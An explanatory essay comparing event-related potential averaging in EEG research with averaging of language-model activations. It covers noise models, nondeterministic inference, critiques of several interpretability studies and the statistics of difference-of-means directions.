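# What averaged activations can and cannot show about how a neural network computes

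## What does averaging over trials measure, in a brain and in a language model?

An event-related potential (ERP) is the average of many recordings of the brain's electrical activity, each aligned to the same kind of event, such as a sound or a button press. A single recording shows little because the response to the event is small and mixed with the brain's other electrical activity. Researchers compute averages that look similar for language models. While a model processes a text, each of its internal units holds a number called an activation. Researchers average activations over many texts, over the words of one text, or over the units themselves, and infer from the result what the model represents. Some of these inferences concern safety, such as whether a model is deceiving its user.

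The arithmetic is the same in both fields, but it removes different things.

### Making an ERP

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage at electrodes on the scalp. *Under the Mind's Hood* (Nobre and van Ede, 2020) dates modern human cognitive neurophysiology to the 1960s, when methods for averaging EEG traces arrived. An early finding was a positive wave about 300 milliseconds after a sound, whose size depended on whether the listener could predict that a sound rather than a flash was coming. Researchers could not have seen this effect in a single trace because, according to Woodman (2010), the background EEG is at least ten times larger than the waves of interest.

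*How many trials does it take to get a significant ERP effect?* (Boudewyn, Luck and colleagues, 2017) shows the usual procedure. Forty students each saw 400 rows of five arrowheads and pressed a button to show which way the middle one pointed. The researchers cut the continuous voltage recording into one segment per trial, from 600 milliseconds before the button press to 400 milliseconds after it. To remove slow drifts, they subtracted from each segment its mean voltage over a short stretch before the press. They discarded segments that contained eye movements and other artifacts. Then they averaged the segments with wrong presses, point by point, did the same for those with right presses, and subtracted the right-press average from the wrong-press average. The result is the error-related negativity, a dip in voltage over the front of the head, usually 5 to 15 microvolts, that starts at about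 the moment of the mistake.

Every press, right or wrong, involves seeing arrows and moving a finger, so both averages contain the brain's response to those things, and averaging more trials doesn't remove it. Subtracting one condition's average from the other's removes what the two share. This works cleanly only if the conditions differ in one mental operation and that operation simply adds its activity to the rest. Psychologists call this assumption "pure insertion", and Nobre and van Ede, discussing its use in early brain imaging, note that it is easy to doubt.

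### The additive model

The case for averaging rests on a simple model. Write $x_i(t)$ for the voltage on trial $i$, at time $t$ after the event. The model splits it into a response $s(t)$, the same on every trial, and noise $n_i(t)$, different on every trial:

$$x_i(t) = s(t) + n_i(t)$$

The average over $N$ trials is then

$$\bar{x}(t) = s(t) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i(t)$$

Averaging leaves the response unchanged. If the noise has a mean of zero, a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and no correlation between trials, the noise remaining in the average has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. Variances of uncorrelated quantities add, so the sum of $N$ noise terms has variance $N\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $N$ divides its variance by $N^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/N$. Halving the remaining noise therefore takes four times as many trials.

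*Standardized Measurement Error* (Luck, Stewart and colleagues, 2021) works through an example from one participant, who saw 80 common stimuli and 20 rare ones. The measure was the mean voltage from 300 to 500 milliseconds after each stimulus. Across the rare trials it had a standard deviation of 5.73 microvolts, so the average of 20 trials has a standard error of $5.73/\sqrt{20} = 1.28$ microvolts. Individual common trials were about as noisy, with a standard deviation of 4.96 microvolts, but there were four times as many, so their average has a standard error of only 0.56 microvolts. The difference between the two averages combines the errors of both and has a standard error of about 1.4 microvolts, mostly from the rare trials.

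All this depends on assumptions that can fail in different ways. If a participant silently counts the rare stimuli and moves the tongue a little at each one, the muscle voltage is locked to the event, and averaging more trials will not remove it. The assumption that the response is the same on every trial is even less secure. *Variability of Single Trial ERP Measures Within a Session is Systematic* calls it false, based on single-trial measurements in 70 adults. Nobre and van Ede object that averaging discards the variation between trials that would help show which stages of processing affect behaviour. Even an average of many trials is only an estimate, because trials vary in timing and some artifacts remain. Nørskov, Jørgensen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this about the averages they use as a reference in *Estimating the Event-Related Potential from Few EEG Trials*.

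Noise that remains after averaging can also look like a real effect. People told to be accurate make fewer errors than people told to be fast, so their error average includes fewer trials and is noisier. Noise tends to make the peak of an average larger than the true peak. *Larger error negativity peak amplitudes for accuracy versus speed instructions* suggests that this may explain part of a well-known difference between the two groups, in which people told to be accurate show a larger peak, as if they processed errors more strongly.

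Even before anyone averages over trials, a scalp electrode records the summed activity of many neurons and cannot isolate a single cell. Woodman estimates that around ten million neurons must be active together to produce a measurable voltage. They must also have roughly the same orientation, since the signals from groups that point opposite ways cancel. An ERP is thus an average over trials of a sum over cells, and adding more trials does not separate the contributions of individual cells.

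### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones so far. At each token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. This vector is the residual stream. The network processes it in layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, and each layer adds something to it:

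$$h_{\text{next}} = h + \text{(output of attention heads)} + \text{(output of MLP)}$$

An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the residual stream as a shared channel that the heads and MLPs take their input from and add their output to, so the vector at any point is the sum of what every earlier part has contributed. Below, "unit" means a single entry in such a vector or a single neuron inside an MLP.

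The same book distinguishes components from features. A component is a place where computation happens, such as a head or a neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being in French. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activations. If $v$ is the direction for "French" and $h$ is the activation vector, the dot product $v \cdot h$ measures how strongly the feature is present. A direction may line up with one unit, but more often it involves many units, and each unit contributes to many features. Networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

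Three tools recur in this field. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input and measures how the output changes. Unlike a probe, it tests whether the activation affects the output. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) uses patching to trace how models reconcile conflicting cues about what a piece of code means. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that reproduces a given behaviour, such as working out which of two people in a sentence received a gift.

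### Three averages in a model

A language model's activations can be averaged over more than one thing. In an invented layer with three units, unit 1 is high for questions, unit 2 for food and unit 3 for trains. Real units seldom match single features this neatly. The first table gives the layer's activations at the last token of four short texts.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
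| Is the soup hot? | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Is the train late? | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| **Mean of questions** | **3** | **2** | **2** |
| The soup is hot. | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| The train is late. | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| **Mean of statements** | **1** | **2** | **2** |
| **Difference of means** | **2** | **0** | **0** |

This is averaging over inputs, the counterpart of averaging over trials. It keeps one value per unit and discards the activations for individual texts. The difference of means isolates unit 1, because soup and trains each occur equally often in both conditions and so cancel out. The question mean, (3, 2, 2), doesn't match the activations for either of the questions averaged.

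Averaging over token positions stays within one text. Here are the activations at every token of the first question:

| Token | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| soup | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| hot | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| ? | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **Mean over tokens** | **1** | **3** | **0** |

Researchers average over token positions to get one vector per text, whatever its length. They could also take the maximum, which would give (3, 6, 0), or only the last token, (3, 4, 0). On unit 1, the mean is a third of the other two values because the unit is inactive for most of the sentence. ERP researchers do something similar when they take the mean voltage over a time window, like the 300 to 500 milliseconds that Luck and colleagues used. Neither token positions nor successive milliseconds are repeats of one event. Each position holds a different token with different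 preceding text, so the additive model gives no reason to expect the differences between positions to be noise.

Averaging over units reduces a whole vector to one number. Applied to the rows of the first table, it gives:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Mean over units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the soup hot? | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2.33 |
| Is the train late? | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2.33 |
| The soup is hot. | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.67 |
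| The train is late. | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1.67 |

The single number still separates questions from statements, but it no longer separates sentences about soup from sentences about trains. An electrode also records a sum, but physics imposes that sum, whereas a researcher studying a model has every unit's value and chooses to add them up. *In Machina N400* (2025), named after an ERP wave that out-of-place words evoke, applies this kind of averaging to Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. The researchers ran 1,520 sentences through the model, half of them ending in a word that made no sense. For each layer, they trained a classifier whose only input was the layer's mean activation.

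Studies often combine these operations, for example by averaging over the tokens in each text and then over the texts. Readers can't tell from a phrase like "the average activation" which operations a study used.

### What there is to remove

EEG recordings differ each time a person is shown the same picture, but a trained language model with fixed weights computes the same activations each time it processes the same text. Averaging a hundred runs of one text therefore gives the same result as a single run.

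This is true up to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long addition depends slightly on the order in which the numbers are added. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that this order is usually not random. One matrix multiplication repeated a thousand times on a graphics processor gave the same result to the last bit. But the order does change with the number of texts the machine processes together (the batch size), which on a public server depends on how many other people are using it.

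In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how much batch size affects activations in three open models. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size left at least 99.9% of the activation vectors at the end of the prompt identical in two of the models, and changed those in the third by less than one part in a million. With bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format, the vectors typically moved by between 0.5% and 1.3% of their length. The shifts had no consistent direction, and each batch size behaved like a fresh draw of rounding error. This fits the additive noise model, so averaging over batch sizes would shrink the noise. But there is little need to do so, because the classifications made by probes at the end of the prompt changed in only 0.076% of cases, and 32-bit arithmetic removes nearly all of the variation. The noise could still matter for very weak features, since 1% of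 the whole vector may not be small compared with the part that a weak feature accounts for.

Larger differences appear when the model writes text. Most chat systems pick each token partly at random. Khatri turned this off and had the models always take the most probable token, but changing the batch size in bfloat16 still made two runs diverge by the twentieth token in 25% of cases, because rounding changed which of two almost equally probable tokens ranked first. After they diverge, the two runs are processing different texts. At the twentieth token, probe verdicts changed in 12.9% of the cases where the texts had diverged and in 0.15% of those where they had not. Most of the instability therefore comes from changed input, which a researcher can avoid by saving the finished text and running it through the model again.

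Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, are a more awkward exception. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the choice of sub-network can depend on the other texts in the batch, because each sub-network has limited capacity. For these models, "the same input" has to include the rest of the batch.

None of this comes close to a background ten times the size of the signal. So what does averaging over inputs remove? The algebra can stay as it was. For texts $i$ of one condition, write

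$$a_i = m + r_i$$

where $a_i$ is the activation vector for text $i$, $m$ is the mean over all texts of that kind, and $r_i$ is the remainder. If a researcher draws $N$ texts at random, the remainder in the average shrinks with $\sqrt{N}$, as before. (In a long vector it can stay sizeable. If each of 4,096 units has a remainder with standard deviation 1, the average of 100 texts is off by about 0.1 per unit, but by about 6.4 in the length of the whole vector.)

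The contents of $r_i$ change. In the first table, the remainder for "Is the soup hot?" is (3, 4, 0) minus (3, 2, 2), or (0, 2, −2), which is the network's representation of soup as opposed to trains. It is the same on every run, and the network would need it to answer the question. Averaging removes it because the researcher was studying questions, not food.

The square-root law also holds when the texts are badly chosen. Suppose all the questions were about soup and all the statements about trains. The difference of means would be (3, 4, 0) minus (1, 0, 4), or (2, 4, −4), and most of it would come from the topic. A thousand more texts of the same sort would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Like the tongue movement, the topic goes along with the condition, so no amount of averaging removes it.

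An ERP also averages away some content. Much of what ERP researchers call noise is brain activity with causes of its own, such as tiredness, a stray thought or the memory of the last trial, and some of it surely affects how the person responds. But the experimenter cannot return a brain to an earlier state, and so cannot tell which part of a single trace was a response to the stimulus and which part had other causes. *Brain responses vary in duration* starts from the premise that neural activity is rarely interpretable until averaging has removed the noise. Someone studying a model can rerun any input, record exactly how its activations differ from the average, and look for what that difference represents.

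Averaging over inputs is therefore optional in a model, though it seldom is in EEG. In the invented layer, one matched pair is enough, because subtracting the activations for the soup statement from those for the soup question gives (2, 0, 0). In real pairs, turning a statement into a question also changes the word order and punctuation, and the network may handle a question about soup somewhat differently from one about trains. Averaging over many pairs reduces the effects specific to soup but not those of word order and punctuation, since every pair shares these changes.

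## What have ERP-style measurements of language models found?

Some researchers use language models to predict human ERPs. The usual predictor is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word a person read, so unexpected words have high surprisal. *EEGym* (Hutchinson, Baek and Cy, 2026), a course project at MIT, compared several predictors on 45,879 single-trial N400 measurements from 98 people. Surprisal helped predict the size of the N400 beyond what word length, frequency and position could, but the amount by which a model's internal activations changed at the word did not. Other researchers test which of a model's layers best fit the brain data. *Exploring Similarity Between Neural and LLM Trajectories in Language Processing* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared sixteen models with EEG from people reading English and Chinese, and found that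 the middle-to-high layers corresponded to the N400. A good fit means that a model's numbers track the brain's, which could happen even if the two produce them differently.

The other way is to test the model instead of a human participant. Researchers run stimuli from two conditions through the model, average its activations for each condition and compare the averages.

### A baker who bakes sunlight

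The closest copy of an ERP experiment is *In Machina N400*. It used 760 pairs of sentences, all following one template with a profession, a location, a verb and an object. The sentences in each pair differed only in the last word, as in "The baker near the school bakes bread" and "The baker near the school bakes sunlight." The researchers looked for the earliest of Phi-2's 32 layers at which the violation could be detected.

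Phi-2 represents each token with 2,560 numbers at each layer, so the baker sentence, with about eight tokens including the full stop, yields about 20,000 numbers per layer. The researchers rescaled each layer's activations across the sentence set, then averaged them over all tokens and units to get one number per sentence. For each layer, a logistic regression classifier turned this number into a probability that the sentence contained a violation. They trained the classifiers on four fifths of the sentences and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this five times so that every sentence was tested once.

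They scored the classifiers by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The ROC curve plots the share of violations caught against the share of false alarms as the cutoff for calling a sentence a violation loosens. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen plausible sentence, with ties counting as half. Suppose three violations score 5, 4 and 2, and three plausible sentences score 3, 1 and 0. The violation scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A classifier with a single input can only rank sentences by that input, so here the AUC measures how well mean activation alone ranks violations above plausible sentences.

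The best layer was 22, with an AUC of 0.723. To decide which layers beat chance, the researchers used a test from brain research. It finds runs of neighbouring layers that all score well, then estimates how often runs as strong would appear if the signs of the scores were random. One run passed, covering layers 18 to 30. The test gives better evidence that such a run exists than of exactly where it starts and ends, so layer 17 may well carry a weaker version of the same signal.

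An AUC of 0.723 is modest, but it is well above chance for one number summarizing 20,000. However, the score may reflect which nouns were used rather than whether they made sense in the sentence. The lexicon gave each profession its own expected object and violation object, so the same nouns recur across many sentences and can appear in both the training and test sentences, a leakage the paper acknowledges. Words like "gravity" and "moonlight" may produce a different mean activation from words like "murals" and "vegetables", whatever comes before them. Using each noun as a sensible ending in one sentence and a senseless one in another would rule this out. For example, "gravity" could be the sensible ending of a sentence about what physicists study.

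### Is the signal missing from the early layers?

The paper draws its main conclusion from the layers where the classifier failed. It states that "the signal is absent from the first layers" and suggests that both models and brains detect semantic anomalies only after integrating enough context. This conclusion does not follow, because the classifier received only the mean.

In the invented layer with units for questions, food and trains, the mean over units was 2.33 for both the soup question and the train question, although the two could be told apart perfectly from units 2 and 3. An early layer of Phi-2 could likewise respond to sunlight in the oven by raising some units and lowering others, leaving the mean unchanged. The rest of the network does not use this mean, because layer normalisation subtracts it before the stream reaches any attention head or MLP.

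To check whether the mean was enough, the researchers added the median, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the same numbers, in every combination. They found no reliable improvement and called the mean sufficient. But shuffling the 20,000 numbers among units and tokens would leave all five statistics unchanged, so the check only compared the mean with other summaries that discard which unit holds which value. The researchers did not compare it with a classifier that kept the units separate.

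Averaging over tokens causes a second problem. Phi-2 reads from left to right, so the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. At "The baker near the school bakes", the two sentences of a pair have identical activations in every layer, and the violation can only affect the noun and the full stop. Write $\delta_{\text{noun}}$ and $\delta_{\text{stop}}$ for the differences at those two positions, averaged over units, and $T$ for the number of tokens. If both nouns are one token long, the difference between the two sentence means is

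$$\mu_{\text{violation}} - \mu_{\text{plausible}} = \frac{\delta_{\text{noun}} + \delta_{\text{stop}}}{T}$$

If two eight-token sentences differ by 0.4 at the noun and not at all at the full stop, their averages differ by only 0.05. The six tokens they share cancel within a pair, but the classifier compares sentences across pairs, where these tokens add differences unrelated to the ending. For example, a sentence about bakers near schools and one about farmers near rivers have different means partly because of those words. When a noun splits into two tokens, $T$ increases and every other token gets less weight. An ERP researcher would avoid most of these problems by measuring only in a window after the critical word.

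The dilution is equally strong in every layer, so it cannot by itself explain why decoding worked at layer 22 but failed at layer 5. Because of the dilution, though, only a large signal would show up.

The paper's second analysis, which keeps the units separate, does find an early difference. The participation ratio measures how many directions a set of activation vectors spreads over:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

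Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction of the data. The ratio is $n$ if the variance is equal along $n$ directions and zero elsewhere, so it is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction. In layers 1 to 6 the violation sentences had the higher ratio, with the largest difference, 1.9 dimensions, at layer 5. The two conditions converged at layer 12, and after that the violations had a slightly lower ratio. The researchers read this as the network first exploring and then settling on an interpretation. A more mundane explanation is that the violation nouns are more varied, which would raise the ratio in the earliest layers because those layers mostly represent the word itself. The paper gives no significance test for the difference. Under either explanation, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the early layers show nothing.

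Studies that give classifiers whole vectors support a weaker version of the conclusion. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) trained linear classifiers to separate plausible from implausible events. For impossible events, the classifiers were almost perfect on late layers and sometimes on middle ones, but worse on early ones. Later layers therefore seem to carry more of this information, but these results don't show that early layers carry none.

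Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, show that a null result can mislead even when the measurement uses whole vectors. They took three older models (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) and, for each layer, fitted a multivariate Gaussian distribution to the token vectors from 1,000 ordinary English sentences. They scored new sentences by how improbable their vectors were under that distribution. In the lower layers, the score mostly tracked how rare a word was. In RoBERTa, the best of the three, grammatical errors such as "the cats won't eating" raised the score at earlier layers than errors of meaning such as "the cats won't bake". Violations of common sense, such as a customer serving a waitress, raised it at no intermediate layer. Yet the model's output was about as accurate on those sentences as on the others, so the model had information that the score did not reflect.

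A fair test of Phi-2's early layers would train a classifier on the full vector at the final noun and test it on nouns it had never seen. If the test reused nouns from training, the classifier could succeed at layer 1 just by recognising "sunlight". *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) uses a related control, which replaces each sentence's activations with a fixed random vector. Any accuracy a classifier reaches on those vectors comes from recognising sentences, because the vectors carry no other information.

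### Choosing units by their average response

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) instead uses averages to select units, which the researchers then disable to see what happens. This way of selecting units comes from brain imaging, where a short scanning experiment called a localizer finds the areas in each person's brain that respond more to one kind of stimulus than to another. For language, the usual contrast is between sentences and lists of made-up words.

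The researchers ran 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 lists of twelve non-words through each of ten models, and recorded every unit at the output of every layer, at the last token. In Llama-3.1-8B this gave 131,072 units to choose from. They ranked the units by Welch's t-statistic,

$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{sent}} - \bar{a}_{\text{non}}}{\sqrt{s^2_{\text{sent}}/240 + s^2_{\text{non}}/240}}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is a unit's average activation in a condition and $s$ is its standard deviation there. The numerator is a difference of means. The denominator penalises units whose responses vary a lot from one stimulus to the next, so a high rank requires a consistent difference as well as a large one. The top 1%, about 1,310 units in Llama-3.1-8B, became the model's "language network".

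They then disabled (ablated) these units and tested the models on three language benchmarks, covering grammar and general language understanding. As a control, they disabled equal numbers of randomly chosen units, three times per model. They also tried two other localizers from neuroscience. One contrasts hard with easy arithmetic, and the other contrasts stories about people's false beliefs with stories about out-of-date photographs to find units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe. The table gives scores in percent, each averaged over ten models. The ten models in the first row and the ten in the other rows have only two in common, because for the harder tests the researchers used only models trained to follow instructions.

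| Localizer | Test | Intact | Top 1% ablated | Random 1% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences v. non-words | Three language benchmarks | 73.3 | 44.8 | 70.9 |
| Hard v. easy arithmetic | MATH, multiple choice | 37.5 | 34.3 | 35.7 |
| False beliefs v. photographs | ToMi | 64.9 | 60.0 | 60.1 |

In the language tests, averaging over inputs identified units that the models depend on. Ablating these units lowered several models to around 50%, the score expected from guessing, on a benchmark that asks which of two sentences is grammatical. Ablating far fewer units, only the top 0.125%, still lowered the average language score to 61.0, compared with 73.1 for random units. In Gemma-2B, ablating 46 units lowered the score from 69.7 to 45.4.

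It is harder to tell what these units do. To match the lengths of the two conditions, the researchers cut every stimulus to at most twelve tokens. Tokenizers break non-words into many pieces, so a list of non-words was probably cut off partway through, often in the middle of a non-word, while most sentences were nearly complete. Some of the contrast may therefore be between whole words and fragments. However, the same units also responded more strongly to new sentences than to scrambled words, non-words in grammatical order, arithmetic or computer code, much as human language areas do. Damage has different effects in people and models, as AlKhamissi and colleagues point out. People who lose their language areas can often still do arithmetic, whereas a model without its language units fails at everything because all its tasks are given as text.

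In the theory-of-mind row, ablating the selected units did no more harm on average than ablating random ones. Ablating the selected units did more harm in Mistral-7B-Instruct (the score fell from 72.5 to 63.0, against 69.0 for random units), but much less in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (from 70.6 to 66.8, against 53.5 for random units). These models may have no compact set of units for reasoning about beliefs, or the measurement may be at fault. The contrast used only ten stories per condition, and for these two localizers the researchers averaged activations over all the tokens of a text instead of taking the last one. Averaging would have shrunk any response confined to the few words where a belief matters, much as the violation response shrank in Phi-2.

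### Continuity from layer to layer

Some researchers treat a model's depth as the counterpart of time in an ERP. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, ran 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia through Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded the residual stream at the last token twice per layer, before the attention heads and before the MLP, which gave 64 snapshots per passage. Most units' activations, averaged over the passages, started near zero, grew with depth and tended to keep their sign.

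They also correlated each unit's value in one snapshot with its value in the next, across the passages. The correlations exceeded 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose in later ones. So did the cosine similarity between successive vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Fernando and Guitchounts found this continuity surprising because the residual stream has no privileged basis. The model would behave the same if its residual stream's coordinates were rotated and the weights adjusted to match, so nothing in the architecture gives single units a lasting role.

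But most of this continuity follows from addition. Each snapshot is the previous one plus an update. If a unit's value has standard deviation $\sigma_h$ across passages, and the update has standard deviation $\sigma_f$ and is uncorrelated with the value, then the correlation between the two snapshots is

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma_f^2/\sigma_h^2}}$$

With a correlation of 0.8, the update can have a standard deviation three quarters as large as that of the value itself. If the updates were pure noise, all of the same size and unrelated to each other, the variance of their sum after $k$ updates would be proportional to $k$, and its correlation with the next snapshot would be $\sqrt{k/(k+1)}$. That is 0.82 after two updates, 0.95 after ten and 0.99 after 63. A random walk therefore also shows correlations that start high and climb, in any coordinates, because adding vectors works the same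 way after a rotation. With thousands of units, the cosine similarities approximately follow the same formula.

The strong correlations show that layers mostly do not erase what earlier layers wrote, though they could have learned to. But this continuity gives little information about what a layer computes. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), which also follows activations through the layers, concludes that the motion between layers is not enough to determine the computation.

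The distance between successive snapshots was roughly constant in the early layers and increased most steeply in the last third of the network. Addition does not explain this growth, since a random walk with equal steps would keep the distance constant. Xiao and colleagues similarly describe models as changing in bursts at the end of processing, in contrast to the brain's continuous activity. Such bursts are compatible with a smooth averaged curve, because a large update can still be small relative to the stream it is added to, and averaging over a thousand passages can hide abrupt changes in the individual curves.

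A second finding seems harder to explain by a random walk. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one value reduces uncertainty about another, even when their relation is not a straight line, fell sharply in the early layers while the correlations rose. For normally distributed values, the two must rise together. The fall may come from how mutual information was calculated, because the paper's formula sums probability densities without multiplying by the width of the grid cells. If the code did the same, the result would fall as activations grew, even if the values depended on each other just as strongly.

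Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each unit's value against its rate of change from layer to layer. They counted 10.74 rotations on average, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. A value rises when its rate of change is positive and falls when that rate is negative, so almost any fluctuating value traces loops in such a plot. Shuffling destroys continuity along with any rotation, so it cannot separate the two. A random walk with the same step sizes would have been a better control. The later conference version leaves out the rotations.

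In their last experiment, they replaced the stream at a chosen layer with points from a two-dimensional plane that captures much of its variation, then checked whether it returned to its usual path. The first version of the paper reports good recovery at layers 7, 15 and 23 and erratic behaviour at layer 0. The conference version reports a pull towards the original position at layers 0 and 7 but not at later layers. Both describe the dynamics as possibly self-correcting, and the second adds that their origin in the architecture or in training remains to be worked out. Outside the plane, each replacement vector had the average value over all passages and all layers, a combination that the model may never produce on real text.

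## When does an average recover something the network uses?

AlKhamissi and colleagues found units that models need for language by comparing average activations, but the same method mostly failed for reasoning about beliefs. Everything that differs between the two conditions affects what such a comparison can find, and some algebra shows how.

### What a difference of means adds up

Suppose each feature $j$ has a direction $f_j$ of length 1, and input $i$ contains that feature with strength $s_{ij}$. The activation for input $i$ is then

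$$a_i = b + \sum_j s_{ij} f_j + e_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector that is present whatever the input, and in real models it is often large. The term $e_i$ is whatever the features leave out, and it averages to zero. Averaging over the inputs in conditions A and B and subtracting gives

$$d = \bar{a}_A - \bar{a}_B = \sum_j \Delta_j f_j, \qquad \Delta_j = \bar{s}_{j,A} - \bar{s}_{j,B}$$

The constant $b$ cancels, leaving a sum of feature directions, each weighted by $\Delta_j$, the change in that feature's average strength between the conditions. To isolate one feature, the researcher needs $\Delta_j$ to be zero for all the others. This only requires their average strengths to match between the conditions, not their strengths on individual inputs.

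In a hypothetical example, a researcher compares harmful and harmless requests to a chatbot. The layer being studied has three units and represents three features. The directions for the harm and chemistry features overlap, as directions do in superposition.

| Feature | Direction | Mean strength, harmful | Mean strength, harmless | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | (1, 0, 0) | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Politeness | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
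| Chemistry | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The difference of means, $d$, is 4 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0, 0.8), or (5.2, 0, 1.6). Its cosine similarity with the harm direction is 0.96, but it measures harm poorly. If the researcher scales $d$ to length 1 and takes its dot product with new activations, each unit of harm raises the result by 0.96 and each unit of chemistry raises it by 0.81, so a student's chemistry homework would score almost as high as a real threat. If the researcher adds chemistry questions to the harmless set until its average chemistry strength is also 3, the difference becomes (4, 0, 0), which points exactly along the harm direction.

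Real datasets are rarely so easy to balance. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length among the things that a difference of means can absorb. Even a single token can be a confound. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that in 71 of 75 training runs, the last token of an instruction explained the readings along a "harm" direction. Length also affects how much each text counts in the average. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) averages over all tokens of all texts at once, which gives a 300-token text ten times the weight of a 30-token one.

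The algebra extends to features that depend on combinations of inputs. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) splits the activations for prompts with three variable parts, A, B and C, into an overall mean, a term for each part, and terms for their combinations. It then averages over all prompts with the same value of B − A. The terms for A, B and C alone each average to zero over these prompts, so the average can isolate the relation between A and B.

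Sometimes no matched condition exists. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, wanted a direction for backtracking, which is when a model abandons one approach to a problem and tries another. They subtracted the average over the whole dataset from the average over the passages with backtracking. If those passages make up a share $p$ of the data, then

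$$\bar{a}_A - \left(p\,\bar{a}_A + (1-p)\,\bar{a}_B\right) = (1-p)(\bar{a}_A - \bar{a}_B)$$

This vector has the same direction as the ordinary difference of means but is shorter. It excludes $b$ but still includes anything that tends to accompany backtracking. Adding the vector on 50 new tasks did make the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

### The best linear classifier

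A difference of means uses only the centres of the two groups and ignores their spread. Suppose the activations in each condition follow a Gaussian distribution, with different means but the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probability densities is then

$$\log \frac{p(a \mid A)}{p(a \mid B)} = d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}a + \text{constant}$$

so the classifier with the fewest errors takes the dot product of $a$ with

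$$w = \Sigma^{-1} d$$

and compares it with a threshold. Statisticians call this linear discriminant analysis. The vectors $w$ and $d$ point the same way when $d$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, which means that variation along $d$ within a condition is uncorrelated with variation at right angles to it. The simplest such case is equal variance in every direction.

In the balanced version of the chemistry example, $d$ is (4, 0, 0). Let the strength of chemistry vary within each condition with a variance of 4, and let each unit carry independent noise with a variance of 1. Then $w$ is proportional to

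$$f_{\text{harm}} - 0.48\, f_{\text{chemistry}} = (0.712,\ 0,\ -0.384)$$

The classifier subtracts some of the chemistry signal because chemistry also affects the first unit. On equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, it misclassifies about 4.6%, compared with 10% for a classifier that uses $d$.

$d$ is the better choice for intervening on the model, because adding $d$ to an activation raises harm and changes nothing else, whereas adding $w$ would also lower chemistry. The most accurate detector of a feature therefore need not be the direction along which the network represents it.

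In practice, $d$ and the weight vector of a trained classifier are often closer in direction than this. A covariance matrix for 4,096 units has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few hundred texts, so researchers usually train classifiers with a penalty on large weights. When the two conditions have equal numbers of texts, a heavy penalty brings the direction of a logistic regression's weights closer to that of $d$. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) found that differences of means and several kinds of trained classifier gave very similar vectors.

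### How many examples it takes

The sampling noise in the two averages carries over to $d$. If the researcher draws $N_A$ and $N_B$ inputs independently, the expected squared length of the error is

$$\frac{\text{tr}\,\Sigma_A}{N_A} + \frac{\text{tr}\,\Sigma_B}{N_B}$$

where the trace, tr, adds up the variances of all the units. With 4,096 units of variance 1 and 128 inputs per condition, this is 64, so the typical error has a length of 8. If the true difference is also 8 long, the estimate has a cosine similarity of only about 0.71 with it. Four times as many inputs would raise the cosine to about 0.89.

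Wenkmann and Garreau studied the common case of comparing a fixed set of examples of a concept with $N$ random ones. They proved that the variance due to the random examples falls as $1/N$ for differences of means and for several trained classifiers. They also computed 50 vectors at each of several values of $N$ from 10 to 300, in models for images, tables and text. The variance fell roughly as predicted, and the difference of means was the most stable method for a given amount of computing.

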